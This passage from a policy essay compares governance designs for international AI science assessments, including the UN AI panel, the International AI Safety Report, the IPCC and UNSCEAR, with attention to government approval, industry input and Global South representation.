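Approving the whole report would also take a two-thirds vote. Fourteen states could therefore block it, and they might use that threat to change a sentence they lacked the votes to amend. Morse and colleagues limited the damage by letting the working groups publish preliminary reports without the council's consent, so a blocked finding would still be public.

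The proposal's most useful feature for weighing expertise against representation is its size, with places for 75 to 100 experts compared with 40 on the UN panel. Morse and colleagues also wanted balance by region, gender and discipline across the working groups as a whole, not within each one. The capabilities group could then recruit mostly people who have tested frontier models. But specialists from Berkeley and London could easily end up writing about what AI can do, while specialists from Nairobi and Dhaka write about access and development. The membership list would look balanced even if nobody from a developing country had worked on the most important finding.

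The UN chose a flatter design, in which the same 40 people plan, draft and edit the report. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that members had ranked the seven working groups and chosen their own, and that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, according to UN Transcripts. A smaller editorial team, with at least one volunteer from each group, handled urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week.

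This gives everyone real authorship and a chance to challenge the wording. But if each member joined one group, the groups averaged fewer than six people, about a third of the size Morse and colleagues proposed. Readers also can't easily tell from the published text how members settled their disputes. Tucker and colleagues objected that the July report presents a "smoothed broad consensus" and asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority views.

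### Should governments approve the text?

Older assessment bodies involve governments to very different degrees, and the comparison helps to show what the UN panel gave up for speed.

| Body | Who drafts | Who reviews | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (summary for policymakers) | Scientists | Governments and outside experts | Governments, line by line, subject to the scientists' veto |
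| UN radiation committee | Scientists | Governments | Scientists |
| Proposal by Morse and colleagues | Independent experts | Council of 40 states, with industry and civil society councils | Experts, or 27 of the 40 states |
| Safety Report | Writers whom the chair appoints | Nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Writers and chair |
| UN panel | Its 40 members | Its 40 members | Its 40 members |

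At the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. Bommasani explains that scientists can veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus, and that governments are not supposed to reopen the agreed text in climate negotiations. The main advantage of approval is that a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it a year later.

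It is also slow, and Oweke observes that it has become harder as climate change has grown more politicized. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. The search for consensus can also exclude extreme possibilities, which are harder to agree on than expected outcomes. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so line-by-line approval would probably weaken the passages that governments most need to read in full.

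The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) has a lighter process, in which governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts but do not approve the final reports. The General Assembly later passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which gives them some official standing.

Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids questions about economic benefits and safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it. These differences are real, but not all of them count against review without approval. AI changes every few months, so the time approval takes is a bigger drawback than in radiation science. The argument about trust is stronger. Governments may tolerate a radiation estimate they never approved because little depends on it, whereas a finding about AI could affect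 their industries and security.

The governments that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot review its drafts, so they still have less say than UNSCEAR's governments. Letting them comment on drafts in writing would be a modest addition. The panel plans its next annual report for a meeting in New York in May 2027, so it could circulate a draft early that year and publish its replies to the comments. Countries with few specialists would gain the least from this, and the panel's members would have less time to add new evidence.

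Governments could also have a say over the rules rather than over the text. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how the body handles conflicts of interest, reviews and disagreements. The UN panel's leaders have to write these rules themselves, because governments could not agree on them and adopted what Oweke calls "a vague resolution out of political expediency". If governments approved the rules, they would have less reason to call the process unfair and no power to delete a finding. But they would have to agree on the rules, which they failed to do in 2025.

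### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and 23 colleagues, including Trager, drew a more radical conclusion from these tensions in August 2024, arguing that no single body could meet all the demands on it. Including more governments makes an assessment slower. Covering more topics interests more countries but gives them more to dispute. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but leaves out the newest information, which companies hold.

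They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, with governments closely involved, much as the IPCC does. An international group of independent academics would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its questions but would otherwise have little influence on it. This second report would continue the Safety Report with wider participation and a permanent host.

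They rated three possible hosts on four criteria. "Robust" means that political and commercial disputes involving the host would not distort the work.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

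The first possible host is a network of government institutes that study and test AI. They have technical staff and contacts with developers, but in 2024 only ten countries and the European Union had committed to founding one. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long produced yearly technical reports but would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organizations, has members worldwide, but it depends on funding for individual projects and might have less leverage with companies. Choosing a host therefore involves the same tradeoff as choosing panelists, because the most inclusive of the three has the least certain access to frontier knowledge.

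Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications, and one already looks doubtful. They rated the network of institutes as robust partly because its members were few and friendly. But the United States, a leading member, is absent from the latest list of nominating countries, which suggests that ties between friendly governments can weaken within two years.

None of the three has taken over. When the first full edition came out, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was still providing it, together with Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

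The other half of the plan was a slow report that governments would help write, but the UN instead created a panel of independent experts who report every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned against almost exactly this. They feared that a purely scientist-led process at the UN would dilute the material on AI risks and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

The first fear, that the UN panel's findings would be diluted, has not come true so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first brief to loss of control and concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The second fear is harder to assess. The General Assembly's vote gave the panel more official standing than the Safety Report has, but governments still have no part in writing or reviewing the text, and their involvement was supposed to be the UN's special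 contribution.

The 2026 Safety Report and the UN panel's report differ mainly in scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the UN panel's work, but the two still overlap. The UN panel also made general-purpose AI its main topic, and both groups have written about loss of control and jobs.

The UN panel and the Safety Report also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two more UN panelists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel in July 2025. Pouget and colleagues recommended some overlap of this kind so that each group could learn from the other. But they warned the UN against relying too heavily on the independent report, since governments that felt excluded from one might reject both.

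The UN panel's July report cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, so a government shouldn't treat agreement between the two as separate confirmations. If the Safety Report misread a study, the UN panel could repeat the mistake, and the person best placed to notice may be Bengio, who approved the original wording. A different chair for one of the reports would make their agreement more informative. The drawback is that few people have Bengio's standing with both scientists and governments.

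Formal coordination may matter less than quality. Pouget and colleagues gave the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it even though it was not a UN product.

### Frontier knowledge without a seat

A panel can also bring in people from frontier companies without letting them write or approve the findings. The simplest way is to ask them to review a draft, as the Safety Report did with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Alibaba and xAI, which also built many of 2025's notable models, are not on its list of reviewers.

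Morse and colleagues wanted an industry council that would meet the expert committee more regularly, at least three times a year. It would include large and small developers as well as companies that only use AI, and a parallel council would represent civil society. Each council could comment on the working draft and add a footnote if its members were unanimous. Competing companies would rarely agree on a footnote, so the industry council would be useful mainly for its meetings, where an engineer might explain why a test result is misleading. The companies would also learn early which findings were likely to embarrass them. Publishing their comments would make it easier to see whether they had used that knowledge to get a passage softened.

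A council that collects opinions can't make companies hand over data. Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries to get it. These organizations would receive confidential information from developers, which might include test results, usage figures, and records of harm. They would combine and anonymize the sensitive parts, then pass on what they could. Governments could require honest reporting, or encourage it by giving legal protection to companies that disclose problems.

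METR's work at Anthropic gave readers an outside group's conclusions, but they can't check the redacted evidence. Readers then have to trust the intermediary instead of the company. That is an improvement if the intermediary is independent and competent, and governments from several regions could help choose it. Giving them that role might do more for representation than adding one more seat to a panel, because whoever decides what counts as sensitive has a lot of influence over what everyone else learns.

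The UN panel has suggested a UN platform for continuous discussion between frontier developers, governments and scientists. It described existing venues, such as AI summits and standards bodies, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". A permanent forum would include more countries, but regular discussion does not by itself oblige companies to disclose anything.

Working groups could also include outsiders as full members. Morse and colleagues would have allowed up to three people with ties to industry or civil society in each group, or 12 across all four. Three would be a fifth of a 15-person group, enough to contribute knowledge but too few to control the text. They would still help write it, so this option brings back the conflicts of interest that the expert committee's rules were meant to prevent. It best suits narrow questions, such as how developers test a model before release.

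The United Nations lets its AI panel consult outside experts informally. Members can ask for help quickly, but the experts' influence is harder to trace. In June, the European Union asked how the panel would keep such consultations transparent and unbiased. A public list of the experts consulted, and the passages they advised on, would address much of this concern.

Bommasani, one of the Safety Report's 33 writers, proposed using a scientific conference instead. He argued that AI policy has good ways of producing and summarizing evidence but none of establishing what scientists agree on, and that NeurIPS should fill the gap. He wrote this before the UN panel existed. NeurIPS had more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024, far more than any panel could consult. He suggested a few inexpensive trials:

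- a permanent working group that would organize discussions throughout the year
- a one-year track for papers that try to resolve disagreements
- debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after it

He chose topics where technical knowledge matters, such as which tests of AI models to trust and whether laws should apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Researchers disagree about whether computing power is a workable proxy for risk.

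Bommasani anticipated two objections. The first was that policy is not the conference's job. He replied that NeurIPS already publishes work on policy and has often widened its scope. The second was that AI researchers disagree too much. He replied that climate scientists had also disagreed strongly, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. Both replies are reasonable. He also acknowledged that the conference depends heavily on industry for attendees, leaders and money, but thought it could manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't withdraw from dealing with its sponsors as a reviewer can withdraw from reviewing a paper.

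The larger problem for an international assessment is that few NeurIPS authors work in Africa or Latin America, so a consensus of NeurIPS researchers would mostly be a consensus of the places that already dominate the field. The surveys still seem worth having. A panel could use them to report what specialists think, for example that 70% trust a given test, without giving any of those specialists a seat.

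### Comment without authorship

The main objection to tiers is that they let organizers claim global participation while the same few countries keep writing the text. The 2026 Safety Report gives this objection considerable support. The table classifies writers and senior advisers by their listed employers and, like the earlier count of the UN panel, counts China as part of the Global South.

| Role in the 2026 Safety Report | From the Global South | Total | Share |
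|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 1 | 33 | 3% |
| Senior advisers | 4 | 24 | 17% |
| Countries that nominated an adviser | 13 | 29 | 45% |

The share falls steadily as people have more control over the text. The one writer counted in it is at Concordia AI in Beijing, so no writer lists an employer in Africa, Latin America or India. Some writers may come from those places, and a few list no employer or one whose location is unclear, but these cases could hardly change the pattern.

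Crippa and Bayer found that comments do change IPCC reports, which defenders of the advisory tier can cite in its favor. They also found that comments were more successful when academics working in the commenting country were on the writing team. If the same is true of the Safety Report, Kenya's comments are less likely to change it than Canada's, even when they are equally good.

A second reply is that governments may not mind. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, though none of the writers lists an Indian employer. In it he said that, for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". This is some evidence that a government can support a report its own institutions had little part in writing. But India had nominated an adviser and was about to host the summit where Britain planned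 to showcase the report, so most other developing countries had less reason to support it.

The best reply is that a tiered structure doesn't require the writers to come from so few places. The Safety Report has no limit on the number of writers, so the chair could add eight people from institutions in the Global South without removing anyone. That would raise the share of writers from such institutions from 3% to 22%. A panel limited to 40 seats can't expand in this way. A larger team is harder to coordinate, and some candidates would need to be paid for their time, but these are much smaller problems than having to choose between a frontier specialist and a Ugandan health researcher.

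Such writers would also have relevant material to contribute. The UN panel's July report describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a message about a patient's treatment. A reviewer who knew of this error could suggest adding a sentence about it, while a writer could make it part of the Safety Report's chapter on reliability and ask whether the tests described in the rest of the chapter would have caught it.

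Another reply is to point to the UN panel, where half the members are citizens of the Global South and every member is an author. Someone who thinks the Safety Report is too northern can read the UN panel's report. This works only as long as governments take both reports seriously on the same questions. If they come to treat the Safety Report as the real science on frontier AI and the UN panel's work as a guide to development, the Global South will again have a voice mainly on subjects other than the most powerful systems.
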